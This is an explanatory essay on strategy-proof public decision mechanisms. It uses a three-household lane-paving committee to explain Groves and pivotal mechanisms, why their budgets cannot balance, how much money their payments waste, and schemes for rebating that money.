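When the lane committee uses the pivotal mechanism, Ana pays £450 that none of the three households may keep. The members would prefer a rule under which whatever some of them pay goes to the others, but no such rule can keep honesty dominant for a committee that always takes the efficient decision. To prove this, we first find every payment rule that makes honesty dominant, then show that none of them balances the budget.

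### Every strategy-proof rule sets a price

With the other members' reports fixed, two of a member's possible reports might lead to the same decision but different payments. She would then do better to lie if the honest report were the one with the higher payment. For any given reports from the others, a strategy-proof rule can therefore charge her only two amounts, one if the committee adopts the proposal and one if it keeps the status quo.

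Let *c* be how much more a member pays if the proposal passes than if it fails. She wants it to pass if her valuation is above *c* and to fail if her valuation is below *c*. For honesty to be her best choice, the committee must adopt the proposal when her report is above *c* and reject it when her report is below *c*. So the extra payment *c* must equal the cutoff at which her report changes the decision.

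In Tideman and Tullock's example, the reports of voters 2 and 3 sum to −$20, so the efficient rule adopts the proposal if voter 1 reports $20 or more. If adoption cost her only $15 and she valued the proposal at $17, she would claim $20 and gain $2. If adoption cost her $25 and she valued the proposal at $22, she would report less than $20 to avoid losing $3. Only a price of $20 removes both incentives to misreport. Athanasiou and Valletta (2021), in *Undominated mechanisms and the provision of a pure public good*, prove this in the same way for committees of two. The argument works for any number of members because it keeps everyone else's report fixed.

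Now write *h*ᵢ for what member *i* pays if the committee keeps the status quo. With *x* equal to 1 for adoption and 0 for the status quo, her payment is

*p*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ*x*.

Both *h*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ may depend on the others' reports but not on hers. If no report of hers can change the decision, she has no cutoff and pays *h*ᵢ. Majority voting with an odd number of members fits this pattern, since a member's cutoff is zero when the others split evenly and she has none otherwise. The price of changing the decision is therefore zero, so voting needs no payments.

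A committee that wants the efficient decision has no choice about the cutoff. The decision must change when member *i*'s report equals −*S*ᵢ, where *S*ᵢ is the sum of the others' reports, so

*p*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ*x*.

This formula describes all the Groves mechanisms for a yes-or-no decision. They differ only in the free term *h*ᵢ, which is max(*S*ᵢ, 0) in the pivotal mechanism. Here is what four choices of the free term would mean for the lane, with negative figures for money received:

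| Free term | Ana pays | Ben pays | Cleo pays | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | £450 | −£350 | −£400 | −£300 |
| max(*S*ᵢ, 0), the pivotal mechanism | £450 | £0 | £0 | £450 |
| max(*S*ᵢ, 0) + £50 | £500 | £50 | £50 | £600 |
| max(*S*ᵢ, 0) − £150 | £300 | −£150 | −£150 | £0 |

Honesty is dominant under all four rules. The last balances the budget, but only by luck. If Ben and Cleo had also favoured paving, nobody would have been pivotal, and the committee would have owed each household £150 with no money to pay it.

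### Could the committee use what it knows about its members?

The derivation assumed that valuations can take any value in some range. The prices of $15 and $25 failed because voter 1 might have valued the proposal at $17 or $22. If everybody knew that valuations came only in multiples of $10, the rule could charge her any price from $10 to $20 for adoption. At any of those prices, a member who valued the proposal at $10 would not gain by getting it adopted, and one who valued it at $20 would not lose. A price of $15 would then be strategy-proof, although it does not belong to the Groves family.

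Economists have asked the same question about decisions with any number of options, where a member's valuation lists what each option is worth to her. Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that only Groves mechanisms are efficient and strategy-proof if members can have any valuations, or any continuous ones. Their proof relied on this wide range of valuations, so it did not exclude a better rule for a committee that knew more about its members.

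Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that the Groves mechanisms are the only ones that make honesty a dominant strategy and always choose the efficient option, provided the set of possible valuations is "smoothly connected". A set is smoothly connected if we can turn any possible valuation gradually into any other without passing through an impossible one, with the values of the relevant options changing at a limited rate along the way. Every convex set meets this condition, where a convex set is one that contains all the weighted averages of any two of its members. A range of sums of money is convex, so the theorem covers yes-or-no decisions even if the committee knows that nobody's valuation exceeds, say, £1,000.

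The result can fail when there are gaps between the possible valuations, as with the multiples of $10. Holmström also constructs a two-person case without such gaps, in which the first person's valuation changes abruptly at a single point for each option. This allows a strategy-proof rule whose payment to her includes an extra term based on her own report. But such cases are unusual, and he calls his theorem "a negative one". Groves mechanisms have unattractive features, above all that their payments need not sum to zero, and narrowing down what members might want does not usually make better rules available.

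### Why the payments cannot sum to zero

Under a Groves mechanism, an honest member's wellbeing equals the total reported value of the decision minus her free term. Suppose a committee of three passes a proposal worth £300 in total. Before subtracting the free terms, the mechanism credits each member with the full £300. That makes £900, although the proposal has created only £300, so the free terms must add up to exactly £600 to balance the budget. They must also equal twice the decision's total value for every other set of reports, which is impossible because each member's free term cannot depend on her own report.

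With two members the proof needs only four cases. Let A's valuation be *a* and B's be *b*. The total value of the efficient decision is max(*a* + *b*, 0), and the payments sum to zero only if

*h*_A(*b*) + *h*_B(*a*) = max(*a* + *b*, 0).

A's free term can depend only on *b*, and B's only on *a*. Suppose *a* is £2 or −£2 and *b* is £1 or −£1.

| A's valuation | B's valuation | What the free terms must add up to | Money the pivotal mechanism collects |
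|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | £1 | £3 | £0 |
| £2 | −£1 | £1 | £1 |
| −£2 | £1 | £0 | £1 |
| −£2 | −£1 | £0 | £0 |

When A's valuation is £2, changing B's from −£1 to £1 must raise the sum of the free terms by £2. Only A's free term can change, so it must be £2 higher when B reports £1. But when A's valuation is −£2, the same change must leave the sum at zero, so A's free term must be the same for both of B's reports. A's free term cannot meet both conditions, so no choice of free terms balances the budget in all four cases.

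These four cases are enough for the proof only because A and B could also hold other valuations. If A's valuation could only be £2 or −£2, and B's only £1 or −£1, the committee could do whatever A wanted and charge nobody. This rule would be efficient because A always has more at stake than B, and it would also be strategy-proof and balanced. Once both can hold any valuation in between, A sometimes has less at stake than B, so the efficient decision sometimes goes against her. By Holmström's theorem, only Groves mechanisms are then both efficient and strategy-proof, and the four cases show that none of them always balances the budget.

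The proof extends to larger committees. Suppose each of three members either gains £1 or loses £3, which makes eight possible combinations. If we add the free terms for every combination with an even number of losers and subtract those for every combination with an odd number, the result is zero. Ana's free term is the same whether she gains or loses, but changing her valuation switches the number of losers between even and odd, so her terms cancel. The other members' terms cancel for the same reason. A balanced budget would require the free terms to add up to twice the decision's total value in every combination. That value is £3 when all three gain and zero otherwise, since a single loser is enough to keep the status quo. The same calculation would therefore have to give £6, so the free terms cannot balance the budget in every combination. For *n* members, a loss of £*n* gives the same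 contradiction.

Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, cite three proofs of the impossibility, by Green and Laffont, by Hurwicz, and by Walker. They also work out when a committee choosing an *amount* of a public good can balance the budget while keeping honesty a dominant strategy. Groves and Loeb had found one such case, in which an amount *K* is worth θ*K* − *K*²/2 to a member, where θ is a number that only she knows. The best amount is the average of the members' θs, and its total value is the square of their sum divided by 2*n*. No term in the expanded square contains more than two members' θs. With three or more members, every term therefore leaves somebody out, and that person's free term can cancel it. With two members, the term containing both θs leaves nobody out, so the budget cannot balance.

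Laffont and Maskin found no balanced mechanism for several other families of valuations and conjectured that the quadratic family was the only nontrivial exception. They set aside trivial cases, such as a group whose members all want the same amount and can simply choose it. No balanced mechanism exists for a yes-or-no decision, because the value of the best decision, max(*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ, 0), cannot be written as a sum of terms that each omit at least one member's value.

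Hashimoto and Shiozawa (2016) point out in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Mechanisms for Public Decision with Money* that deciding by lottery does not help either. An efficient rule has to choose the better option with certainty, so it can use chance only to break ties. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet balanced the budget, but their rule makes honesty best only on average, given what members believe about one another.

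### Why every rebate must be zero

If the budget can't balance, the committee might still want to return some of the money. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) describes every Groves mechanism as the pivotal mechanism plus a rebate to each member, which the committee calculates from the other members' reports. The rebate is max(*S*ᵢ, 0) − *h*ᵢ. In the table for the lane, a £150 rebate turns the pivotal mechanism into the rule on the last line, and the £50 fee is a rebate of −£50.

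In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner prove that every rebate in a strategy-proof mechanism must be zero if the mechanism meets three conditions. The decision must be anonymous, so that swapping two members' reports does not change it. The mechanism must never run a deficit. It must also satisfy universal participation, which means that no member would do better by abstaining and leaving the decision to the others.

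The committee can't promise Ben part of Ana's £450, because a different report from him could leave it with no money to pay the rebate. His rebate can depend only on Ana's report of £600 and Cleo's of −£250, so it would have been the same if he had reported £600 instead of −£200. But the total would then have been £950, and the lane would still have been paved without any one of the three reports, so nobody would have paid anything.

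The general proof has two steps:

1. **Whatever the others report, each member has a report that leaves nobody pivotal.** Suppose the proposal would pass if she reported zero. Let her copy the highest report among the others. She isn't pivotal, because the proposal passes without her. The member she copied isn't pivotal either, because leaving out either of them leaves the same set of figures, and an anonymous rule treats them alike. Supporters with lower reports have even less influence, and opponents of a proposal that passes are never pivotal. If the proposal would fail when she reported zero, she copies the strongest opponent instead.
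2. **A rebate can be neither negative nor positive.** A member with a valuation of zero doesn't care what the committee decides, and an honest report never makes her pivotal. If her rebate were negative, she would be paying for nothing and would do better to abstain. Her rebate doesn't depend on her own report, so it can't be negative for any other valuation either. Now suppose some member's rebate is positive. By the first step, she has a report that leaves nobody pivotal. The committee would then collect nothing but still owe her the rebate, and since nobody else's rebate is negative, it would run a deficit.

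Drexl and Kleiner let the committee threaten anyone who abstains with whichever decision she likes less. The threat does not affect the second step, because a member with a valuation of zero is indifferent between the two decisions.

A rule that adds up the reports is anonymous, except perhaps in how it breaks ties, because a sum is the same in any order. Among rules that always take the efficient decision, the pivotal mechanism is therefore the only one that is strategy-proof, satisfies universal participation and never runs a deficit. Anonymity matters for other decision rules. If the committee ignored Cleo's report, she couldn't affect whether Ana was pivotal, so the committee could give Ana's payment to Cleo without giving her a reason to lie. But it would sometimes make an inefficient decision because it ignored Cleo's losses.

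In an auction where the bids are 18, 21 and 24, the lowest bidder can't bring the winner's payment below 21 by changing her bid, so the auctioneer can promise her a share of that 21. A committee has no such guaranteed revenue, because any member can reduce everyone's payment to zero by reporting a high enough value for the winning side.

The lemma also covers inefficient decisions, and Drexl and Kleiner use it to find which rules can balance the budget. When every rebate is zero, the payments sum to zero only if nobody ever pays, so the price of changing the decision must be zero for every member who can change it. The decision can then depend only on who is for and who is against the proposal, and under anonymity only on how many are on each side. The only balanced rules that meet their conditions are therefore equivalent to qualified majority voting, in which a proposal passes if at least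 a fixed number of members support it. In 1982, Laffont and Maskin published a related result that did not use a participation condition but required that the committee never reject an outcome that everyone would prefer.

### What if members could not abstain?

The proof that rebates are zero uses universal participation to rule out negative rebates, which are extra charges. A committee that could compel its members to take part might charge them extra for some sets of reports so that it could return more for others. But Hervé Moulin proved in 1986 that, even with compulsory participation, no other Groves mechanism that avoids a deficit leaves the members as a group at least as well off as the pivotal mechanism does for every set of valuations and better off for some. As Guo and colleagues explain, his result covers any finite number of costless options and generalises Laffont and Maskin's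 earlier result for two.

The four cases with two members show why. Whatever free terms the committee chooses, it must collect £2 more in total from the two cases where A and B disagree than from the two where they agree. If it never runs a deficit, it must therefore collect at least £2 across the two disagreements. The pivotal mechanism collects £1 in each and nothing when A and B agree. Another rule that never runs a deficit could collect less in one disagreement only by collecting more in the other.

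Guo and colleagues find that no other Groves mechanism beats the pivotal mechanism when members share a project's cost equally, but that some do when the shares are unequal. This exception must come from limits on what a project can be worth to each member, because if net valuations could be any sum of money, unequal shares would only relabel them and Moulin's result would still apply. Every mechanism that beats the pivotal one sometimes pays money out to a member, so the pivotal mechanism remains unbeaten among those in which members only ever pay, even with unequal shares. *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems* (2008) describes how an early optimality result of this kind "dashed hope" of losing less money through simultaneous reports, and instead studies members who report in a random order.

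For two members, Athanasiou and Valletta's 2021 paper shows that no strategy-proof, anonymous rule without a deficit leaves both members at least as well off as the pivotal mechanism does and at least one better off. This includes rules outside the Groves family that occasionally take the wrong decision. The pivotal mechanism is the only Groves mechanism that cannot be improved on in this way, and a unanimity rule is the only balanced rule that cannot. Some odd rules share this property, including ones that sometimes reject the option both members prefer, so the property is not enough to recommend a rule. In 2016, Hashimoto and Shiozawa listed the question for three or more members as open, in a setting that also allowed lotteries.

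### Different guarantees lead to different rules

According to Hashimoto and Shiozawa's summary, Moulin also showed that the pivotal mechanism is the only one that is strategy-proof, always produces the efficient decision and guarantees each member at least a certain level of wellbeing. Their model excludes deficits from the start. Drexl and Kleiner's lemma has much the same structure. Its guarantee is universal participation, which means that each member does at least as well as she would by leaving the decision to the others and paying nothing.

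Moulin's results allow members to have any valuations. Nakamura (2019), in *Strategy-proof characterizations of the pivotal mechanisms on restricted domains*, works out exactly which narrower sets of valuations preserve them. The results can fail on a narrower set. Suppose a committee has two members, Dan, who is known to gain between £50 and £60 from a proposal, and Eve, who is known to lose between £30 and £40. The proposal always passes, and Dan always pays at least £30. The committee can return £30 to either of them every time without running a deficit or affecting anybody's incentives. Holmström's theorem still holds, so this rule is a Groves mechanism, but it isn't the pivotal one. Rebates can be ruled out only if the range of valuations includes cases in which nobody pays.

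Universal participation ensures that Ben doesn't lose by taking part, but he can still lose £200 from the paving itself. A stronger guarantee, that every member ends up at least as well off as under the status quo, would rule out the pivotal mechanism. Drexl and Kleiner note that unanimity is the only voting rule that meets this guarantee. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023) also arrive at unanimity when they require voluntary participation and anonymity, and that no other strategy-proof rule without a deficit dominate the chosen one.

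If the committee insists on a balanced budget instead, it has to give up some efficient decisions. Hashimoto and Shiozawa characterise a rule that balances the budget by drawing one member at random to sit out, applying the pivotal mechanism to the rest and giving their payments to the member who sat out. They prove that this is the only rule that is strategy-proof and balanced, treats members with equal valuations equally, and chooses the efficient option with a probability equal to the share of members whose absence would not overturn it. Of the three members, only Ana's absence would overturn the decision to pave the lane, so the committee would pave it with a probability of two-thirds.

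## How much money do the payments take from the committee?

In Tideman and Tullock's three-voter example, voter 1 pays $20 and voter 3 pays $30, so the group gives up $50 for a decision worth $10 to it. Together, the three voters end up $40 worse off than if they had kept the status quo without using the mechanism. The lane committee also ends up worse off, because Ana pays £450 to bring about a total gain of £150.

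### An efficient decision with a poor result

The pivotal mechanism's payments go outside the group, so the members keep the value of the decision minus the money collected. If the payments went to other members instead, the efficient decision would also leave the group with the most to share. Economists use **first-best welfare** to mean the members' total welfare under the efficient decision with no payments. For the three voters, first-best welfare is $10, but the mechanism collects $50, which leaves them with −$40.

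Members can also pay a lot to keep things as they are. In the example from *A Primer on Strategic Games*, the two opponents pay a total of 11 to block a project that would have left the group worse off by only 1.

The committee can't fix this by keeping the status quo whenever the payments would exceed the gain, because that rule can give a voter a reason to lie. Under it, voter 1's honest report of $30 would leave the status quo in place. If she reported $50 instead, the total reported gain would be $30, and the payments, $20 from her and $10 from voter 3, would no longer exceed it. The proposal would pass, and she would pay $20 for something worth $30 to her.

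There is a limit to how much the committee can pay. When a proposal passes, each pivotal supporter pays her report minus the total of all reports. Together, these payments can't exceed the supporters' combined reports minus that total, which equals the opponents' combined losses. In the three-voter example, that limit is $60. When a proposal fails, the limit is what its supporters would have gained. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, give a looser limit of half the sum of all the reports, ignoring minus signs.

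The payments reach both limits when the reports sum to exactly zero. Suppose a proposal would take £100 from each of five members and give £100 to each of the other five. The committee pays £500 in total whichever way the tie is broken. If the proposal passes, each of the five winners pays £100, which is their whole gain, and the five losers are still £100 poorer each. If it fails, each of the five opponents pays £100 to keep the £100 they already had.

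### Tideman and Tullock's estimate

Tideman and Tullock thought the money collected would be too little to matter in all but very small groups. Their estimate is for a group choosing how much of a public good to buy, with each voter's share of the cost fixed in advance. A voter who wants more or less than the others shifts the quantity slightly and pays for the harm this does to them. That harm grows with the square of the shift away from the quantity the others prefer, so a small shift leads to a very small payment.

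They calculate that a voter's payment is roughly *Q*(Δ*P*)², where *Q* is total spending and Δ*P* is the difference between what one more dollar of spending is worth to her and her share of that dollar. They assume that the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the desired quantity responds to price, is about 2.

Tideman and Tullock then guess at the size of Δ*P*. With *N* voters, the average share is 1/*N* of each dollar, and they call it "implausible" that (Δ*P*)² would average more than 1/*N*², meaning that the typical gap is no larger than the typical share. On that assumption, each voter pays about *Q*/*N*², and all voters together pay about *Q*/*N*, or one voter's share of the cost. For the annual US federal budget, they estimate a total of around $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person.

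For a country, the total would be small even if the guess were badly wrong. If the typical gap were ten times as large, the total would be a hundred times as large, or $200,000. In a group of three, however, one voter's share is a third of the cost. A later note, *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax* (1986), uses explicit assumptions, including a constant cost per unit and a common limit on how elastic anyone's demand can be.

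Tideman and Tullock's picture of a total that does not grow with the group is consistent with the result for the quadratic valuations that Groves and Loeb used, θ*K* − *K*²/2. If the members' θs are independent with a standard deviation of σ, the expected payments under the pivotal mechanism add up to σ²/2, however many members there are.

But a yes-or-no decision can't shift a little. Tideman and Tullock are right that, with many voters, most likely no single report will change the decision on any given occasion, and nobody will pay. When a report does change it, the others may lose a great deal, and many members may be pivotal at once. The average cost has to include these rare occasions.

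### Large groups that lean one way

Suppose each member's valuation is an independent draw from the same distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ is not zero, the expected total for *n* members moves away from zero in proportion to *n*, while the total's standard deviation grows only with √*n*. If the mean is £10 and the standard deviation is £100, the total for 100 members has a mean of £1,000 and a standard deviation of £1,000. For 10,000 members, the mean is £100,000 and the standard deviation is £10,000. A member can be pivotal only if the other members' reports sum to a figure closer to zero than her own report, which almost never happens in the larger group.

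Drexl and Kleiner use this to give a short proof that the expected total tends to zero, assuming that valuations lie within fixed limits. A pivotal member never pays more than her own valuation. The expected total is therefore at most *n* times the largest possible valuation times the chance that the others' sum is close enough to zero, or far enough on the unexpected side of it, for one member to change the decision. That chance shrinks faster than 1/*n*, so the product tends to zero.

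Green and Laffont had already proved this for means other than zero, with a further condition on how quickly the distribution of the others' sum thins out. Córdoba and Hammond (1998) report in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* that Rob's *Asymptotic efficiency of the demand revealing mechanism* (1982) extended the result to more general probability distributions. They describe both results without mentioning the mean, which matters because the expected total payment grows with the group when the mean is zero.

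### Large groups that are evenly divided

The following calculation uses the normal approximation for the sum of many independent valuations, whose mean is now zero.

1. The sum *S* of the other reports has a standard deviation of about σ√*n*. Near zero, its probability density is therefore about 1/(σ√(2π*n*)).
2. A member with valuation *v* pays |*S*| when *S* has the opposite sign to *v* and is smaller in size. Over that short range the density hardly changes, so her expected payment is *v*²/2 times the density.
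3. The average of *v*² is σ². The expected payment is therefore σ/(2√(2π*n*)) per member, and for all *n* members it is σ√*n*/(2√(2π)), or about 0.20σ√*n*.
4. Under the efficient decision, the committee gains the total of the valuations when it is positive and nothing otherwise. The average gain is σ√*n*/√(2π), or about 0.40σ√*n*.

The payments take half of first-best welfare, however large the group becomes.

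Green and colleagues reach the same limit for the payments when the distribution of valuations has a finite variance and a single peak at its mean of zero. They also calculate the exact total payments for normally distributed valuations. Dividing that total by first-best welfare shows that the committee loses a share of √(*n*(*n* − 1)) − (*n* − 1), which is 41% for two members, 45% for three and 49% for ten. Other distributions give somewhat different figures in small groups. In an example from Drexl and Kleiner, two members have valuations spread evenly between −3 and 3. First-best welfare averages 1, and the committee loses half of it under the pivotal mechanism.

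Here are the averages per decision for normally distributed valuations with a standard deviation of £100:

| Members | First-best welfare | Money collected | Left for the members | Collected per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £69 | £31 | £38 | £10.35 |
| 10 | £126 | £61 | £65 | £6.14 |
| 100 | £399 | £199 | £200 | £1.99 |
| 10,000 | £3,989 | £1,995 | £1,995 | £0.20 |

The payments in the last column can look negligible unless they are compared with the benefit of deciding correctly. Both become tiny per head as the group grows, and the benefit is only 40p each in a group of 10,000.

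Hellwig (2021) proves in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* that the money collected tends to zero "in probability" as the group grows, meaning that the chance of collecting more than any given sum becomes very small. When valuations have fixed limits, nobody can be pivotal unless the total lies within a fixed distance of zero, which is rare in a large group. This is consistent with the table because the rare payments are so large that the average can still grow.

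Suppose 10,000 members each gain or lose £100 from a proposal, with equal chances. Members pay only if the two sides tie exactly, which happens about eight times in a thousand. In a tie, 5,000 people pay £100 each, so £500,000 leaves the group. The payments average about £3,989 per decision, which equals the whole of first-best welfare. With 10,001 members, nobody ever pays because a tie is impossible. Green and colleagues left open whether the expected payments settle at a fixed multiple of √*n* for every distribution with a mean of zero. They don't in this case, because they alternate between zero when *n* is odd and about 0.40σ√*n* when *n* is even.

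### Which case is closer to committee business?

Green and colleagues consider the zero-mean case to be "of central importance" in practice. The payments vanish when a large population leans one way, but a planner who knows about that lean is already almost certain which decision is efficient and hardly needs a mechanism.

To compare the two effects, we can again assume normal valuations with a mean of £10 and a standard deviation of £100. A committee that knew the mean could adopt every such proposal. The table shows how much it would gain, on average, by using the mechanism to reject the bad ones, and how much it would pay.

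| Members | Value of always adopting | Improvement from asking | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £100 | £82 | £59 |
| 100 | £1,000 | £83 | £121 |
| 1,000 | £10,000 | £0.67 | £4.26 |

For a committee of ten, the mechanism improves decisions by more than it takes in payments. A hundred members would pay £121 for better decisions worth £83, so they would do better to adopt the proposals without using the mechanism. With a thousand members, both sums are trivial, but the payments are still larger. In large groups, the payments exceed the value of the improvement once the expected total is more than about 0.6 of the total's standard deviation away from zero.

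This comparison assumes the committee knows which way its members lean. Often it doesn't, and one proposal may be popular while the next is not. Hellwig models this as a shock that moves everybody's valuation together. Suppose the mean valuation varies between proposals, following a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of £50, while individual members still differ from the mean by about £100. By the same method as before, the expected payments in a large group total about £40 per decision, however many members it has. For 100 members, first-best welfare is about £2,030, so the payments take only 2% of it. Most proposals in this mixture are clearly good or clearly bad, and the payments come from the few close ones.

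The cost therefore depends on which decisions the committee uses the mechanism for. If it uses the mechanism for every agenda item, the payments may be small compared with the gains. If members settle the obvious items by a show of hands and use the mechanism only for disputes, they are using it where the payments are largest.

A small committee is usually closer to the evenly divided case, because a few members' valuations can easily outweigh a general leaning. With nine members, the mean valuation must be a third of σ from zero for the expected total to be even one of its standard deviations from zero. The expected payments would then still be about 60% of what they are when the mean is zero.

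All these figures depend on how the valuations are related. Hellwig's shock makes members more likely to agree, which keeps the payments down. When one member's gain is another's loss, as in the proposal to move £100 from five members to the other five, the total of their valuations stays near zero and the payments can be much higher than they would be with independent valuations.

### Is money paid to an outsider lost?

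Tideman and Tullock argue that the excess revenues "deserve to be ignored". They say that in all but very small groups the money would come to less than the cost of administering the decision, and that economists do not normally count the cost of reaching a decision when they judge its result. They add that anyone who does count it should also count the cost of other ways of deciding. That last point is fair, but the argument that the payments are small is weaker when the decision is yes-or-no. Tideman and Tullock compare the payments with total spending, but the members of an evenly divided group should compare them with what they gain by deciding correctly.

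Drexl and Kleiner count every pound that goes to an outside agency as a loss. Members care about their money, so a planner who wants to maximise their welfare has to care about it too. Groups also often choose their own decision rules, and will consider what they would pay under each one.

To keep its members honest, the committee has to give the payments to someone whose income doesn't matter to any of them. Suppose Ana's payment for the lane went to a village hall that Ben uses. By reporting a loss of £300 instead of £200, he could raise her payment from £450 to £550. The lane would still be paved and he would still pay nothing, but the hall would get another £100. The members as a group therefore lose the money, even if it goes to a hospital that can spend it. Someone who also counts the patients' welfare might see no loss at all.

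## Can the money be returned without spoiling the incentives?

Suppose the lane committee divides Ana's £450 equally, so that each household gets £150. If everyone reports honestly, Ana is £300 better off than if the lane had stayed as it was, Ben is £50 worse off and Cleo is £100 worse off. No money leaves the lane, but Ben now has a reason to lie. If he reports a loss of £350 instead of £200, the total falls to zero, so the committee still paves the lane, but Ana's payment rises to £600 and Ben's share rises from £150 to £200.

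Cleo can also gain £50, by reporting a loss of £400. If she and Ben both misreport, the total is −£150 and the lane stays unpaved. Ben and Cleo are pivotal and pay £200 and £250, which the committee again divides into three shares of £150. Ben and Cleo end up as well off as if everyone had been honest, but Ana gets £150 instead of £300.

An equal split also gives winners a reason to understate their values. In Tideman and Tullock's three-voter example, it would return $16.67 to each voter. If voter 1 reports $20 instead of $30, the proposal still passes, but voter 3's payment rises from $30 to $40 and everybody's share rises to $20. Pivotal members pay more when the margin is narrower, so anyone who is confident of the outcome wants to narrow the margin, which losers can do by exaggerating their values and winners by understating theirs.

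Tideman and Tullock think an equal split would distort reports very little with more than 100 or so voters, because usually no single vote would change the outcome and there would be no money to share. They are right about a voter who doesn't know how the others will report. If the valuations of 100 voters are independent with a mean of zero, a voter who expects the others to be honest does best by exaggerating only about half of one per cent. A better-informed voter can gain much more. Suppose 51 voters gain £100 each and 49 lose £100 each. The total is £200, so nobody is pivotal. An opponent who knows the count can report a loss of £290, which cuts the total to £10. Each supporter then has to pay £90, and the opponent's share of the £4,590 is £45.90.

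### Giving the money to people without a say

A refund doesn't spoil the incentives if the person who gets it cannot affect its size, which is why Tideman and Tullock would give the money to nonvoters. They also suggest that pairs of communities exchange what they collect. The lane committee could send its £450 to the committee of a neighbouring lane and receive whatever that committee collects. Ben can't change what the neighbours pay, so he has no reason to misreport. If the two committees face similar decisions, each gets back about as much as it gives, on average. But the exchange has to be unconditional, because if the neighbours would end it after a year in which they received little, the members of Ana's committee would want to raise one another's payments.

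Together, the two committees always make efficient decisions and balance their budget, and honesty remains a dominant strategy. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which assumes that every member has a stake in the decision. The neighbours have no stake in paving Ana's lane, so they can receive the money without their reports affecting the amount.

A committee without neighbours can create an outsider by leaving one of its own members out of the decision. Cavallo (2006), in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, credits the computer scientist Boi Faltings with a scheme of this kind, in which a subset of the members decides and the rest receive the payments. In the version that Hashimoto and Shiozawa characterised, the committee draws one member at random to sit out. For the lane, this **sampling scheme** has three equally likely results:

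| Member left out | Decision | Payment | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Not paved | None | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Ben | Paved | Ana pays Ben £250 | £350 | £50 | −£250 | £150 |
| Cleo | Paved | Ana pays Cleo £200 | £400 | −£200 | −£50 | £150 |

Honesty is still dominant, because the members who decide face the ordinary pivotal mechanism and the one who sits out cannot affect the decision or any payment. The average total is £100, compared with −£300 when Ana's payment leaves the lane. But leaving one member out gives the committee a one-in-three chance of making the wrong decision.

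In a large population, many people can be left out of the vote. Green and Laffont proposed asking only a random sample, so that those asked would have a better reason to inform themselves. The payments could then go to everyone outside the sample.

### Rebates calculated from the others' reports

A committee that wants to hear from all its members can calculate each member's rebate from the other members' reports. Bailey (1997), in *The Demand Revealing Process*, argued that this could return the surplus. Just as the pivotal mechanism bases a member's payment on what the others would have decided without her, Bailey's rule bases her rebate on what they would have paid without her. Guo and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal-in-Expectation Redistribution Mechanisms*, compare his rule with Cavallo's later one. Under Bailey's rule, each of *n* members receives 1/*n* of the money that the mechanism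 would collect in her absence.

If Ben were absent, Ana would pay £250 to overrule Cleo, so Ben receives £83.33. If Cleo were absent, Ana would pay £200, so Cleo receives £66.67. If Ana were absent, nobody would pay, so she receives no rebate. The rebates total £150, so the lane loses £300 instead of £450.

The rebates return a larger share of the payments in larger groups. If valuations are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £100, a committee of ten collects an average of £61 per decision and returns £58 of it. A committee of a hundred collects an average of £199 and returns all but £1.

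These are averages, and sometimes the committee owes more than it has collected. When three members report +£50, +£40 and −£20, none of them is pivotal and nobody pays. But if either supporter were absent, the other would pay £20, so the committee owes each supporter £6.67 but has collected nothing. Bailey accepted such errors on the grounds that they average zero and vanish as the economy grows. In a yes-or-no decision, though, a single error can be very large. Suppose 10,001 people each gain or lose £100, and the supporters win by one. Nobody is pivotal. But if any one supporter were absent, the two sides would tie, and the remaining 5,000 supporters would pay a total of £500,000. The committee therefore owes each of the 5,001 supporters about £50, a deficit of about £250,000. Somebody outside the group would have to cover it, perhaps in return for keeping the surpluses on other occasions.

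Cavallo's rebate never causes a deficit. Each member receives 1/*n* of the smallest sum the mechanism could collect across all the reports she could make, given the other members' reports. The sum actually collected is at least that large for every member, so the *n* rebates together can't exceed it.

This works well in auctions. In Cavallo's example, four bidders value an object at 10, 8, 5 and 4, and the winner pays 8. Each bidder gets back a quarter of the second-highest bid among the other three. That bid is 5 for the two highest bidders and 8 for the other two, so the rebates add up to 6.5 and only 1.5 leaves the group. In general, the group loses 2/*n* times the gap between the second and third bids, which shrinks toward zero as the number of bidders *n* grows.

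In a committee decision, Cavallo's rebate is always zero, because every member has some report that would leave nobody pivotal. Guo and colleagues show that this holds even if the committee knows that each member's benefit is between zero and the project's full cost, because at least one of those two reports would always leave nobody pivotal.

If members report in turn, the last one can sometimes choose a report that spares the others their payments, at no cost to herself. *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems* shows that if every member is willing to do this, there is always an order of reporting in which nobody pays. But a member who has just lost the decision has little reason to help the winners. Reporting in turn also weakens the case for honesty among members who report early, since later members can react to their reports.

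### Charging members who change nothing

A committee that can compel its members to take part can also pay for rebates with extra charges. Any such rule that does better than the pivotal mechanism in some cases does worse in others, so researchers have looked for the rule that leaves members the largest share of first-best welfare in the worst case.

They measure welfare differently from the earlier calculations. If the committee rejects the project, they count the unspent cost as welfare, and if it adopts the project, they count the full benefits. This raises first-best welfare for the lane from £150 to £1,350 and makes every mechanism look better. A guarantee of two-thirds of this would still allow the committee to lose £450, three times what it gains from paving.

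Even on this measure, the pivotal mechanism guarantees only 1/*n* of first-best welfare. With three members, the worst case is when Ana's benefit is £1,200 and the others' are zero. The lane is then just worth paving, and Ana pays £800 on top of her £400 share of the cost, which leaves the group with a third of first-best welfare. In *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*, Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues (2012) started from the 1/*n* figure and looked for the best guarantee that any efficient, strategy-proof mechanism could offer without a deficit. For three members, they found a mechanism that guarantees two-thirds and proved that no other such mechanism can guarantee more.

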